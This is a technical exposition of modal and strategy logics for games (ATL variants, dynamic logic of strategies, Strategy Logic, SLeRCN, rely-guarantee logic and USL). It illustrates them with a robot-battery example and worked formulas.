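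Whether the commitment lasts only one step depends on memory. Take $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle_{robot \mapsto rest}\, F\, low$ at High. With memory, the robot can rest once and then work, so the formula is true. But Herzig and colleagues define ATLEA with memoryless strategies, and a memoryless strategy that rests at High rests there on every visit, so under their definition the formula is false. They give an example of the same form to show that the truth of an ATLEA formula can depend on whether strategies have memory. The example also conflicts with one of the laws they list as valid, which replaces a commitment on an until formula with a commitment on its first step alone. In the battery game, $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle_{robot \mapsto rest}\, X\, \langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle F\, low$ is true at High even with memoryless strategies, because the inner operator allows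 a new strategy. The law would make the two formulas equivalent, so it holds only if strategies have memory.

### Keeping a strategy that permits several actions

In all four logics, a player committed to a strategy has only one action available at each step. A coalition bound by such a strategy has no choices left, so, as Ågotnes and colleagues note, $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle X\, \langle\langle B\rangle\rangle X\varphi$ is equivalent to $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle X\, \langle\langle\emptyset\rangle\rangle X\varphi$ under irrevocable strategies.

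Suppose instead that a player can commit to a nondeterministic strategy and that the reduced structure keeps all the actions it permits. Then an inner operator can ask what the player can still do within the commitment. Take the requirement that the robot stays safe and has a real choice whenever the battery is high:

$$\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle G\, (\neg flat \,\wedge\, (high \rightarrow \langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle X\, low \wedge \langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle X\, high)).$$

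In ATL the formula is true at High, but even the strategy of always resting makes it true, because the inner operators are evaluated without regard to that strategy. With irrevocable deterministic strategies the formula is false, because the robot has only one action left at High, and that action leads either to Low or to High, but not both. With irrevocable nondeterministic strategies it is true, but the strategy must leave the choice open. The cautious strategy does, since it permits both actions at High and forbids work at Low.

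The proof that strategies permitting sets of actions guarantee no more than deterministic ones does not apply to this reading. That proof replaces a nondeterministic strategy with a deterministic selection from it and relies on every remaining play still satisfying the goal. Here the goal depends on what the robot may still do at High, so the same play can satisfy it under the cautious strategy and violate it under a selection from that strategy.

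## Strategies as relations in dynamic logic

A strategy also stays in force if the formula contains a description of it. The logician Johan van Benthem proposed this because most game logics quantify over strategies without describing any. *In Praise of Strategies* (van Benthem 2010) calls this habit "∃-sickness", after the symbol for "there is". For example, the formula $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle G\,\neg flat$ is true if some strategy works, but doesn't specify which one. CATL has names for strategies, but a name doesn't show how a strategy is built. Van Benthem instead writes strategies as programs.

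### Programs and their operations

Propositional dynamic logic (PDL) is a logic for reasoning about what programs do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic*, Fischer and Ladner introduced it in 1979, building on earlier work by Pratt. A program is a binary relation on states, which contains $(s,t)$ if some run starts at $s$ and ends at $t$. The model supplies the relations for atomic programs, such as single moves, and four operations build larger programs from them.

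| Program | Reading | Contains $(s,t)$ when |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi?$ | test: go on if $\varphi$ is true, otherwise fail | $s = t$ and $\varphi$ is true at $s$ |
| $\alpha;\beta$ | sequence: do $\alpha$, then $\beta$ | $\alpha$ leads from $s$ to some $u$, and $\beta$ from $u$ to $t$ |
| $\alpha\cup\beta$ | choice: do $\alpha$ or $\beta$ | $\alpha$ or $\beta$ contains $(s,t)$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | iteration: repeat $\alpha$ finitely often, perhaps zero times | a finite chain of $\alpha$-steps leads from $s$ to $t$ |

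The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ is true at $s$ if $\varphi$ is true after every run of $\alpha$ from $s$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ is true at $s$ if $\varphi$ is true after some run of $\alpha$ from $s$.

### Relations that leave a choice

Van Benthem works with game trees in which the players take turns. A strategy for player $i$ is a relation between the nodes of the tree. At $i$'s turns, it links each node to the successors that the strategy permits, which can be several but must be at least one. At the other player's turns, it links each node to all its successors. Each node corresponds to a history, so such a relation is a nondeterministic strategy.

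Van Benthem's reason is that people seldom have complete recipes. In *Extensive Games as Process Models* (2001), he writes that we usually have "some vaguer plan", which rules out some actions and leaves others open. In later workshop notes, *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Strategies*, he adds that he sees plans as less deterministic than strategies, and as something an agent is aware of and commits to. His argument is about what a theory of plans should describe, so it is consistent with the earlier proof that permitting several actions never lets a player guarantee more.

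His central formula is $\{\sigma, i\}\varphi$, which means that if $i$ follows $\sigma$, play passes only through positions where $\varphi$ is true, whatever the other player $j$ does. PDL can already express it:

$$\{\sigma,i\}\varphi \;=\; [((turn_i?;\sigma)\cup(turn_j?;move_j))^*]\,\varphi,$$

where $move_j$ is the union of all moves available to $j$. Each repetition is one move, so every position that play can reach is the end of some run.

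### The cautious strategy as a program

In the battery game the robot and the weather move at the same time. A simple way to fit this into PDL is to make rest and work atomic programs and link each state to every state that the action can lead to in any weather. The cautious strategy, which forbids only work at Low, is then

$$caut \;=\; (low?;rest)\,\cup\,(\neg low?;(rest\cup work)).$$

To evaluate $[caut^*]\neg flat$ at High, one computes the relations from the inside out.

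| Program | Pairs |
|---|---|
| $rest$ | (High, High), (Low, High), (Flat, Flat) |
| $work$ | (High, Low), (Low, Low), (Low, Flat), (Flat, Flat) |
| $low?;rest$ | (Low, High) |
| $\neg low?;(rest\cup work)$ | (High, High), (High, Low), (Flat, Flat) |
| $caut$ | (High, High), (High, Low), (Low, High), (Flat, Flat) |
| $caut^*$ | the same pairs and (Low, Low) |

From High, $caut^*$ leads only to High and Low. Neither is flat, so the formula is true.

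PDL's loop rule lets a proof avoid computing the iteration. If $\varphi\to[\alpha]\varphi$ is true at every state, so is $\varphi\to[\alpha^*]\varphi$. One step of $caut$ never leads from a non-flat state to a flat one, so by this rule no number of steps does.

Because the strategy has a name, a formula can use it more than once. The previous section ended with the requirement that the robot stay safe and have a real choice whenever the battery is high. In PDL it becomes

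$$[caut^*]\,(\neg flat \wedge (high\to\langle caut\rangle low\wedge\langle caut\rangle high)),$$

which is true at High. If $rest$ replaces $caut$, the formula is false, because a robot that always rests never reaches Low. But $\langle\alpha\rangle$ doesn't distinguish the robot's choices from the weather's, so the formula measures the robot's freedom correctly only because the weather has no influence at High.

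A program can also encode memory through the order of its steps. Starting at High, $((work\cup(rest;work));rest)^*$ lets the robot rest at most once before it works, as in the earlier strategy with memory. However, $[\alpha]$ looks only at the states where a run ends. Every complete loop ends at High, so

$$[((work\cup(rest;work));rest)^*]\,high$$

is true at High, although the battery is low in the middle of each loop. In a further paper, van Benthem, in *Reasoning About Strategies*, notes that flat programs are normally enough. These combine single moves with tests and have no iteration of their own. He also acknowledges that PDL is geared towards programs that terminate. Iteration covers only finite runs, so it can't express that an infinite run returns to Low again and again.

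### Combining strategies, and getting stuck

Strategies written as programs can be combined, and the logic has laws for the results. One that van Benthem gives is

$$(\{\sigma,i\}\varphi\wedge\{\tau,i\}\psi)\to\{\sigma\cap\tau,i\}(\varphi\wedge\psi).$$

The law for the intersection of two strategies needs an intersection operation, which plain PDL lacks. The corresponding law for union fails, even if both strategies guarantee the same property. Suppose one strategy has the robot work at High and rest at Low, and another has it rest at High and work at Low. Each is safe if the robot starts at High. Their union permits both actions in both states, so the robot can work at High, then work again at Low and drain the battery.

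The law for intersection is valid partly because $[\alpha]\varphi$ is vacuously true whenever $\alpha$ has no runs. If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ have no move in common at some position, the combined program has no run past it. *The Dynamic Logic of Policies and Contingent Planning* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for plans whose actions have uncertain results. In its example, a friend gives you a lift towards work and drops you at either the train station or the bus station, depending on traffic. Trams leave only from the train station. The plan $ride;tram$ has at least one complete run, and every complete run gets you to work, so both $\langle ride;tram\rangle work$ and $[ride;tram]work$ are true, where $work$ means being at work. But the plan can still fail, because you cannot take a tram if your friend drops you at the bus station.

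Bolander and colleagues therefore add a third operator, "$\pi$ is strong for $\varphi$". A single action $a$ is strong for $\varphi$ when it is possible and all its results satisfy $\varphi$, which is written $\langle a\rangle\top\wedge[a]\varphi$, where $\top$ is always true. A sequence must meet this condition at every step, so $ride;tram$ fails. A plan that takes a cab from the bus station and allows either a tram or a cab from the train station succeeds. Bolander and colleagues prove that a planning task has a solution exactly when some program without iteration is strong for its goal.

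### Stating that no strategy exists

The formulas so far refer to each strategy by name. Plain PDL can't state that the weather has no way of forcing the battery down to Low, because this is a claim about infinitely many strategies and PDL can't quantify over them. Van Benthem writes that for such claims "no natural explicit equivalent will do", and he keeps a second operator, $\{i\}\varphi$, which means that $i$ has some strategy that keeps play in positions where $\varphi$ is true. He sees named strategies and this operator as different levels of detail, to be used together.

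PDL can't define $\{i\}\varphi$, but the modal μ-calculus, which extends it with fixed points, can. Van Benthem gives the definition

$$\{i\}\varphi \;=\; \nu q.\,\big(\varphi\wedge((turn_i\wedge\langle move_i\rangle q)\vee(turn_j\wedge[move_j]q))\big).$$

Here $\nu q$ stands for the greatest fixed point, the set that the shrinking computation for "always" in ATL also finds. It contains positions, not strategies, but a program can use it as a test:

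$$\sigma_{\varphi,i} \;=\; turn_i?;\,move_i;\,(\{i\}\varphi)?$$

The program $\sigma_{\varphi,i}$ permits any move after which player $i$ can still succeed. If the robot moves first in each round and the weather second, this program for $\neg flat$ permits the same actions at High and Low as the cautious strategy. Van Benthem shows that $\{i\}\varphi$ is equivalent to $\{\sigma_{\varphi,i},i\}\varphi$, but calls this a "triviality result" because the program's test depends on the answer to the question that a strategy should settle. More informative strategies test only the present or the past.

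### Group strategies as programs

Van Eijck (2013), in *PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic*, avoids the quantifier by restricting the logic to one-shot games, in which all players choose at the same time from finite sets of actions. A state is a profile, which lists each player's chosen action. The atomic programs are vectors with one entry per player. Each entry is an action, ?? for any action, or !! for the player's current action.

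A single round at Low is such a game. In the program (rest, ??), the robot rests and the weather makes any choice. In (rest, !!), the robot switches to rest and the weather keeps its current choice. The formula $[(rest, ??)]\neg flat$ is true and $[(work, ??)]\neg flat$ is false.

Van Benthem obtains a group's strategy by intersecting its members' strategies. Van Eijck instead starts with complete profiles and forms unions, so (rest, ??) is the union of (rest, mild) and (rest, harsh). Unions also solve the previous section's problem of the two robots that must go the same way, because the program (left, left) ∪ (right, right) permits exactly the safe joint choices.

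The entry !! makes it possible to say that no player would gain by changing only their own choice, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Repeated play fits in too, because the state records the previous round. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player cooperates (c) or defects (d), the strategy of copying the opponent's last move is, for player 2,

$$\big(((c,??)?;(??,c))\,\cup\,((d,??)?;(??,d))\big)^*.$$

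The proof system adds five axioms about vectors to those of PDL:

- After a vector is executed, the profile matches it.
- Every vector can be executed, so no single vector can get a player stuck.
- A vector without ?? has only one result.
- A formula about a vector with ?? is equivalent to the conjunction of the formulas with each action in its place.
- An entry !! can be replaced by the player's current action.

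Van Eijck reports that the system is complete, and that model checking takes polynomial time, as it does for PDL.

To say that a coalition can force $\varphi$, he lists its options. Coalition logic has an operator for this, much like $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle X$ in ATL, and van Eijck translates it into a disjunction with one $[c]\varphi$ for each group strategy $c$. For the robot at Low, "can avoid Flat in this round" becomes

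$$[(rest,??)]\neg flat\,\vee\,[(work,??)]\neg flat,$$

and the negation of such a formula expresses that the coalition has no way to succeed. The list is finite but grows quickly, since $k$ players with $m$ actions each have $m^k$ group strategies. For the whole battery game it would be infinite. Van Eijck names both restrictions as limitations. He suggests adding a quantifier over individual strategies to allow infinite sets of actions, and a record of who has already moved to go beyond one-shot games.

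### Partial strategies with structure

Van Benthem shows that if formulas can tell the nodes of a finite game tree apart, a program can define any strategy in the tree by listing its moves. Ramanujam and Simon (2008), in *Dynamic Logic on Games with Structured Strategies*, object that this doesn't carry over well to games on graphs, where play can cycle. A player also often can't see the whole position, and doesn't know the opponent's full strategy. In *A logical structure for strategies*, they therefore build strategies from conditions that a player can observe. Their games are turn-based, and each specification $\sigma$ gives a set $\sigma(s)$ of permitted actions at every position $s$ where the player moves.

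| Specification | Permitted actions at $s$ |
|---|---|
| $[\psi\mapsto a]$ | only $a$ if $\psi$ is true, otherwise all |
| $\sigma+\tau$ | $\sigma(s)\cup\tau(s)$ |
| $\sigma\cdot\tau$ | $\sigma(s)\cap\tau(s)$ |
| $\pi\Rightarrow\sigma$ | $\sigma(s)$ if the opponent's moves so far all conform to $\pi$, otherwise all |

The condition $\psi$ can refer to the past. The cautious strategy is simply $[low\mapsto rest]$, since whatever a specification doesn't mention remains permitted.

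The last rule makes a strategy depend on how the opponent seems to play. One example is the sabotage game, in which a runner moves along the edges of a graph and a blocker removes one edge after each move. Under the runner's specification, if the blocker has always removed an edge next to the runner's position, the runner should move to a neighbouring node with several edges, where one exists. This rule of thumb leaves most of the runner's moves open.

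The formula $\sigma\leadsto_i\beta$ is true if, wherever play can go while $i$ follows $\sigma$, $\beta$ is true and $\sigma$ permits an available move whenever $i$ has to make one. Requiring a permitted move prevents the error that Bolander and colleagues found in $[\alpha]\varphi$. For example, $[low\mapsto rest]\cdot[low\mapsto work]$ permits nothing at Low, and play can reach Low from High, so this specification guarantees nothing.

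Ramanujam and Simon give a complete axiomatisation. Some axioms break a specification into its parts; for instance, $\sigma+\tau$ permits an action exactly when $\sigma$ or $\tau$ does. An induction rule is used to prove guarantees of the form $\sigma\leadsto_i\beta$. To apply it, one finds a property that is true now, implies $\beta$, and stays true after every move that $\sigma$ permits and every move by the opponent, and checks that $\sigma$ always permits $i$ at least one move. When the robot moves first in each round, a suitable property for the cautious strategy is that the battery isn't flat and the robot hasn't just chosen to work at Low.

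The formula $\sigma\leadsto\gamma$ requires every way of following $\sigma$ to ensure $\gamma$. The 2008 logic has a formula that requires only one way to do so. In a finite game $g$, $\langle(g,\sigma)\rangle\gamma$ is true if the player has some strategy that conforms to $\sigma$ and ensures $\gamma$ at the end. The specification $null$ permits every action, so $\langle(g,null)\rangle\gamma$ is true if the player has any strategy that ensures $\gamma$. Ramanujam and Simon use this to recover the missing quantifier over strategies. In two rounds of the battery game from Low, $\langle(g,null)\rangle\neg flat$ is true because the robot can rest first, but $null\leadsto\neg flat$ is false because $null$ also permits work. An engineer whose robot may take any action that $\sigma$ permits therefore needs to check $\sigma\leadsto\gamma$.

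Ramanujam and Simon also use the new formula to compare specifications. They count $\sigma$ as at least as good as $\sigma'$ if, for every level of reward, $\langle(g,\sigma)\rangle$ holds whenever $\langle(g,\sigma')\rangle$ does. $null$ is then never worse than any other specification, since every strategy conforms to it. The comparison therefore measures what a player could achieve within a specification, not how well the specification guides the player.

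Their programs are pairs of a game and a specification, combined by choice, sequence and iteration, so a plan for a second game can depend on how the opponent played the first. This logic also has a complete axiomatisation, and it is decidable. But outside van Eijck's finite lists, none of these formulas can introduce an unnamed strategy and then refer back to it, as in "there is a safe strategy, and a stricter version of it also reaches Low", because that requires variables for strategies.

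## SLeRCN, a strategy logic with a refinement operator

Variables for strategies came with the logic that Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced in *Strategy Logic* (2007). It covers turn-based games between two players. The variable $x$ ranges over deterministic strategies of player 1 and $y$ over those of player 2, and $\psi(x,y)$ is true if the one play that results from $x$ and $y$ satisfies $\psi$. The ATL formula $\langle\langle 1\rangle\rangle\psi$ becomes $\exists x\,\forall y\,\psi(x,y)$. Because $x$ keeps its value, a formula can use it more than once, as in

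$$\exists x\,\big(\exists y_1\,(G\,p)(x,y_1)\wedge\exists y_2\,(G\,q)(x,y_2)\big),$$

which restates the game-logic formula $\exists\exists 1\,(E\,G\,p\wedge E\,G\,q)$, the earlier example of what ATL* can't express.

Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Strategies: On the Model-Checking Problem*, extended the logic to concurrent games with any number of players. They separate the choice of a strategy from its use. A quantifier chooses a strategy $x$, and the binding $(a,x)$ makes player $a$ follow it. If $\chi$ records the current strategy of every variable and player, the two new clauses are

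- $s\models_\chi \exists x\,\varphi$ if $s\models_{\chi[x\mapsto f]}\varphi$ for some strategy $f$;
- $s\models_\chi (a,x)\varphi$ if $s\models_{\chi[a\mapsto\chi(x)]}\varphi$.

Two players can therefore share one strategy, and one player can switch strategies in the middle of a play while the others keep theirs.

### Nash equilibria in Strategy Logic

If player $i$ has the goal $\psi_i$, a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by switching alone, exists when

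$$\exists x_1\dots\exists x_n\,(1,x_1)\dots(n,x_n)\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\big((\exists y\,(i,y)\,\psi_i)\to\psi_i\big).$$

The inner binding $(i,y)$ replaces only player $i$'s strategy. Each conjunct means that if player $i$ could reach the goal by switching strategies, player $i$ already reaches it.

Suppose the robot's goal in the battery game is $G F\,low$, the weather's goal is $F\,flat$, and play starts at High. If the robot always works and the weather is always mild, the battery stays at Low and the robot reaches its goal. This is not an equilibrium, because the weather could switch to harsh and drain the battery. If the robot instead works at High and rests at Low, the weather can't gain by switching, so the robot's strategy forms an equilibrium with any weather strategy. Since the robot can always secure its goal with this strategy, in every equilibrium the robot reaches its goal and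 the weather does not reach its own.

For turn-based games with two players, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that ATL* can also express the existence of an equilibrium. For an equilibrium in which only player 1 succeeds, player 1 needs a strategy that produces $\psi_1$ with at least one strategy of player 2 and prevents $\psi_2$ against all of them. If the goals don't depend on how a play begins, such a strategy exists exactly when some play satisfies $\psi_1\wedge\neg\psi_2$ and never leaves the states from which player 1 can prevent $\psi_2$. Player 1 follows that play and switches to preventing $\psi_2$ if player 2 departs from it.

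In a three-player game, the player who punishes a deviation may need to know which of the other two deviated. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-player game that contains two identical copies of one part. The game has an equilibrium, but merging the copies produces a game that has none. The two games are bisimilar (they match step by step), so every ATL* formula has the same truth value in both. Therefore no ATL* formula can express in general that an equilibrium exists.

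### The grammar of SLeRCN

Griffith and Gunter added nondeterministic strategies to Strategy Logic. They named the result SLeRCN (rhymes with "gherkin"), for Strategy Logic extended with Refinement, CGS (concurrent game structures) and Nondeterminism. Their paper is dated 30 November 2012 in the University of Illinois repository. Its first page is marked "To appear in EPTCS", a series of computer science proceedings, but the repository entry has no volume number. The paper is not in the series' 2013 volume for the first Strategic Reasoning workshop, edited by Mogavero, Murano and Vardi, so it is safest to treat it as a manuscript.

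Formulas $\Phi$ are true or false after a history, and formulas $\Psi$ on a play that continues it:

$$\Phi ::= p \mid \neg\Phi \mid \Phi\wedge\Phi \mid \exists x_a\,\Phi \mid x_a\sqsubseteq y_a \mid \Psi(\zeta)$$

$$\Psi ::= \Phi \mid \neg\Psi \mid \Psi\wedge\Psi \mid X\Psi \mid \Psi\,U\,\Psi$$

Every variable belongs to one player, so players cannot share a strategy, which the logic of Mogavero and colleagues allows. The tuple $\zeta$ contains one variable for each player. In the battery game it is a pair $(x,w)$, with $x$ for the robot and $w$ for the weather.

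A variable for player $a$ stands for one of $a$'s nondeterministic strategies, which may use memory. Let $\Gamma$ assign a strategy to every variable, and let $h$ be the current history. The clauses that differ from ordinary temporal logic are

- $h\models_\Gamma \exists x_a\,\varphi$ if $h\models_{\Gamma[x_a\mapsto\sigma]}\varphi$ for some strategy $\sigma$ of player $a$;
- $h\models_\Gamma \psi(\zeta)$ if every continuation of $h$ that the strategies in $\zeta$ allow satisfies $\psi$;
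- $h\models_\Gamma x_a\sqsubseteq y_a$ if $\Gamma(x_a)(h h')\subseteq\Gamma(y_a)(h h')$ for every finite sequence of states $h'$, including the empty one.

Since $\psi(\zeta)$ covers all outcomes, the position of a negation matters. Let $x$ be the cautious strategy, which permits both actions at High and only rest at Low, and let $w$ be any strategy for the weather. At High:

| Formula | Meaning | Truth value |
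|---|---|---|
| $(F\,low)(x,w)$ | every outcome reaches Low | false |
| $(\neg F\,low)(x,w)$ | no outcome reaches Low | false |
| $\neg(F\,low)(x,w)$ | some outcome never reaches Low | true |
| $\neg(\neg F\,low)(x,w)$ | some outcome reaches Low | true |

Chatterjee and colleagues required every state formula inside a path formula to be closed, so it could not mention a strategy chosen further out. Griffith and Gunter dropped this restriction. As a result, SLeRCN can express the earlier requirement of safety with a real choice at High, and without naming the strategy:

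$$\exists x\,\forall w\,\big(G\,(\neg flat\wedge(high\to\neg(X\neg low)(x,w)\wedge\neg(X\neg high)(x,w)))\big)(x,w).$$

The cautious strategy makes this true at High. The inner formulas refer to the same $x$ as the outer one, so they measure the freedom this strategy leaves.

### Refinement from the current history on

The operator $\sqsubseteq$ makes it possible to relate one unnamed strategy to another. For example, the formula

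$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(y\sqsubseteq x\wedge\forall w\,((G\neg flat)(x,w)\wedge\neg(F\,low)(x,w)\wedge(F\,low)(y,w))\big)$$

means that some safe strategy does not guarantee reaching Low but has a refinement that does. At High, $x$ can again be the cautious strategy, and $y$ can work at High and rest elsewhere.

The refinement operator compares strategies only from the current history onward. Suppose one strategy prescribes work in the first round and rest in every later round, while another always prescribes rest. The first does not refine the second at the start, but it does after one round. Once refinement holds, it continues to hold, because the clause covers all later histories. The clause also covers continuations that neither strategy allows, so two strategies with the same outcomes need not refine each other.

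Griffith and Gunter use the operator to define determinism:

$$DETER(x)\;=\;\forall y\,(y\sqsubseteq x\to x\sqsubseteq y).$$

If $x$ permits two actions after some continuation of the current history, let $y$ permit only one of them there and agree with $x$ elsewhere. Then $y$ refines $x$ but $x$ does not refine $y$, so $DETER(x)$ is false. If $x$ permits exactly one action after every continuation, the only nonempty subset of each permitted set is the set itself, so every refinement of $x$ equals $x$ from now on and $DETER(x)$ is true.

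$DETER(x)$ identifies the strategies that permit exactly one action at each state only because permitted sets must be nonempty. Without that rule, a strategy that permits nothing would refine every other strategy, so a strategy that permits one action would have a strict refinement. $DETER(x)$ would then be true only of a strategy that permits no action.

$DETER(x)$ does not restrict what $x$ permitted in the past. The truth of a formula depends only on what the strategies permit from the current history on, so one can replace each earlier set of actions with a single action without affecting whether the formula is true. Therefore, as Griffith and Gunter prove, $\exists x\,(DETER(x)\wedge\varphi)$ is true exactly when some fully deterministic strategy satisfies $\varphi$.

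### Translating ATL and Strategy Logic

To translate $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle\psi$, one chooses strategies for the coalition $B$ and then considers all strategies of the other players:

$$\exists x_B\,\forall y_{\bar B}\,\Big(\psi'(x_B,y_{\bar B})\wedge\bigwedge_{b\in B}DETER(x_b)\Big),$$

where $\psi'$ is the translation of $\psi$. Griffith and Gunter add the determinism condition as a conjunct after both quantifiers, and in that position it must cover only the members of $B$. If it also covered the opponents, the formula would require all their strategies to be deterministic. For $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle G\,\neg flat$ it would be false at every state, because the weather has a strategy that permits both mild and harsh.

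The opponents need no condition, because a nondeterministic strategy allows only plays that they could also produce with deterministic strategies. The condition on $B$ is also unnecessary. Griffith and Gunter remark that omitting every $DETER$ gives a kind of nondeterministic ATL, but the truth values stay the same, since we proved earlier that permitting sets of actions does not let strategies guarantee anything more.

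Strategy Logic does need the condition, and for every variable. Its game graphs first become concurrent game structures in which the player whose turn it is picks the next state and the other has a single idle action. Then $\exists x\,\varphi$ becomes $\exists x\,(DETER(x)\wedge\varphi')$. Since $\forall x$ abbreviates $\neg\exists x\,\neg$, a universal quantifier becomes $\forall x\,(DETER(x)\to\varphi')$, with determinism as a premise. In Strategy Logic

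$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(\psi(x,y)\vee(\neg\psi)(x,y)\big)$$

is always true, because two deterministic strategies produce one play, which either satisfies $\psi$ or doesn't. Without the premise the translated formula can be false, as the cautious strategy and $F\,low$ show.

### Relying on other players

Engineers often design a component on the assumption that the other components behave in a certain way. In *Using Locales to Define a Rely-Guarantee Temporal Logic*, Mansky and Gunter (2012) built a logic, usually abbreviated RGTL, around such assumptions. In their example, two players each have a toggle for the same light. The light changes if exactly one of them pushes and otherwise stays as it is. Player 1 wants the light to come on at some point and stay on. Neither player can guarantee this alone. But if player 1 can rely on player 2 to stop pushing eventually, player 1 can achieve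 it by pushing whenever the light is off and not pushing whenever it is on.

(The transition formula in the paper omits the previous state of the light. With that formula, a light that is off when player 2 stops would stay off, so the example works only as the prose describes it.)

RGTL formulas are true or false under a system strategy $\sigma$, which gives every player a nondeterministic strategy and stays in force throughout the formula, so $A$ ranges over the outcomes of $\sigma$. The main operator, the rely-guarantee arrow, has the clause

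$$h\models_\sigma \varphi_1\overset{B}{\Rrightarrow}\varphi_2\quad\text{if for every }\tau_B\sqsubseteq\sigma_B:\;\text{if } h\models_{(\tau_B,\nu_{\bar B})}\varphi_1\text{ for all }\nu_{\bar B},\text{ then } h\models_{(\tau_B,\sigma_{\bar B})}\varphi_2.$$

Here $B$ is the group the other players rely on. For every way $B$ can narrow its current strategies to ensure $\varphi_1$ whatever the others do, $\varphi_2$ must be true when the others keep their current strategies. Nondeterministic strategies are useful here because the other players don't need to know exactly what $B$ will do. The light example requires only that player 2 stops at some time.

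In the battery game, let the robot always work and let the weather permit everything. Then

$$A\,G\,\neg flat\;\overset{weather}{\Rrightarrow}\;A\,G F\,low$$

is true at High. To keep the battery from going flat whatever the robot does, the weather must be mild whenever the robot could drain it. The robot can then work for ever at Low. Like an ordinary implication, the arrow can also be true for an unhelpful reason. If the current strategy of the weather permits only harsh, no refinement of it ensures $G\,\neg flat$, and the formula is true although the robot drains the battery.

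#### Combining guarantees

Mansky and Gunter prove a rule for combining components. Suppose group $C$ guarantees $g_C$ if it can rely on everyone else for $r_C$, and a separate group $D$ guarantees $g_D$ if it can rely on everyone else for $r_D$. Suppose also that, under all strategies, $r_C\wedge g_C$ implies $r_D$ and $r_D\wedge g_D$ implies $r_C$. Then $C$ and $D$ together guarantee $g_C\wedge g_D$ if they can rely on the remaining players for $r_C$. This reliance on the remaining players keeps the argument from being circular, since neither group's assumption rests only on the other's, but it also limits the rule. If $C$ and $D$ include all the players, nobody remains to ensure $r_C$, so the rule is useful only if $r_C$ is true under every strategy.

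Mansky and Gunter checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle. They left the type of strategy as a parameter, aiming to cover both memoryless strategies and strategies with memory, but one of their axioms excludes memoryless strategies. It requires that for every outcome of a strategy, some refinement has only that outcome. The cautious strategy has the outcome High, High, Low, High, High, Low, and so on. A memoryless refinement with this outcome must permit both actions at High, so it has other outcomes too. Mansky and Gunter prove that all the axioms hold for nondeterministic strategies with memory.

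#### The translation into SLeRCN

Mansky and Gunter translated ATL* into RGTL but had no algorithm for deciding whether an RGTL formula is true in a given structure. They expected an extension of Strategy Logic to supply one, and SLeRCN did. Its translation of RGTL carries along a tuple $\zeta$ of variables that stand for the strategies in force. $A\psi$ becomes $\psi'(\zeta)$. For the arrow, Griffith and Gunter introduce two fresh sets of variables, one for the narrowed strategies of $B$ and one for the arbitrary strategies of the others. With $\zeta=(x,w)$, and without the fresh variables that the result doesn't use, the battery formula becomes

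$$\forall w_1\,\big((w_1\sqsubseteq w\wedge\forall x_2\,(G\,\neg flat)(x_2,w_1))\to(G F\,low)(x,w_1)\big).$$

The variable $w_1$ stands for a narrower strategy of the weather. In the formula, $w_1$ is first tested against every robot strategy $x_2$ and then combined with the robot's current strategy $x$. Since model checking for SLeRCN is decidable, though with very high complexity, it is decidable for RGTL too.

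### Qualitative Nash equilibria

Once strategies are nondeterministic, a tuple of them can have many outcomes, some good for a player and some bad. Griffith and Gunter give a player the score 1 if all outcomes satisfy the player's goal and 0 otherwise. A qualitative Nash equilibrium is a tuple of strategies in which no player can raise their own score by switching alone. For a set $P$ of players who are to score 1, they define

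$$PAYOFF(P,\zeta)=\bigwedge_{a\in P}\psi_a(\zeta)\wedge\bigwedge_{a\notin P}\neg\psi_a(\zeta),$$

$$NASH(P)=\exists X\,\Big(PAYOFF(P,\zeta_X)\wedge\bigwedge_{a\notin P}\forall y_a\,\neg\psi_a(\zeta_X[a\mapsto y_a])\Big).$$

$X$ contains one variable for each player and $\zeta_X$ assigns each player their own variable. Only the players who score 0 need checking, because the others can't do better. An equilibrium exists if $NASH(P)$ is true for at least one set $P$.

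If the robot's goal is $G F\,low$ and the weather's goal is $F\,flat$, the cautious strategy is not part of an equilibrium at High. The robot might rest forever under this strategy, so it scores 0, and it can raise its score to 1 by always working at High.

In other games, nondeterminism creates equilibria. Suppose that in the earlier game, where two players each pick 1 or 2, player 1 wants the numbers to match and player 2 wants them to differ. With deterministic strategies there is no equilibrium, since the loser can always win by switching numbers. But it is an equilibrium for both players to permit both numbers, because both score 0 and neither can ensure success by changing strategy alone.

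Every game has a qualitative equilibrium. To construct one, start with all players permitting every action. As long as some player without a fixed strategy can guarantee their goal given the other players' current strategies, fix a strategy that does so. Players with fixed strategies keep their score of 1, because fixing more strategies only removes outcomes. When none of the remaining players can guarantee their goal, they all score 0 and none of them can improve alone. The disjunction of $NASH(P)$ over all sets $P$ is therefore always true, and only the formulas for particular sets $P$ are informative.

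To ask the usual question about deterministic equilibria, one can add $DETER(x_a)$ for every variable in $X$. The variables $y_a$ need no such condition, again because permitting several actions at a state never guarantees more than permitting one. Griffith and Gunter mention another scoring rule, under which a player scores 1 if at least one outcome satisfies their goal. That rule makes an equilibrium even easier to find. If all players permit every action, nobody can gain by switching, because a narrower strategy never adds an outcome.

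## Updatable Strategy Logic, in which a player can narrow or revoke a strategy

In Strategy Logic, a player who receives a new strategy stops following the old one. SLeRCN can express that the new strategy refines the old one by comparing the two variables, but the player still switches from one to the other. In *Towards an Updatable Strategy Logic*, Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil (2013) proposed USL, in which a binding adds a strategy to those a player already follows, and the player must keep to all of them. A separate operator, the unbinder, removes a strategy. They see USL as a synthesis of two views, that strategies are irrevocable (Ågotnes and colleagues) and that every new operator discards them (ATL).

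### Choices as sets of next states

A player can follow two different strategies at once only if the strategies leave some options open. Chareton and colleagues therefore use models in which a choice is a set of possible next states, as in the alternating transition systems of the first ATL paper. Those systems require the players' choices to have exactly one state in common, but USL's models require only at least one, so several next states can remain possible even after every player has chosen.

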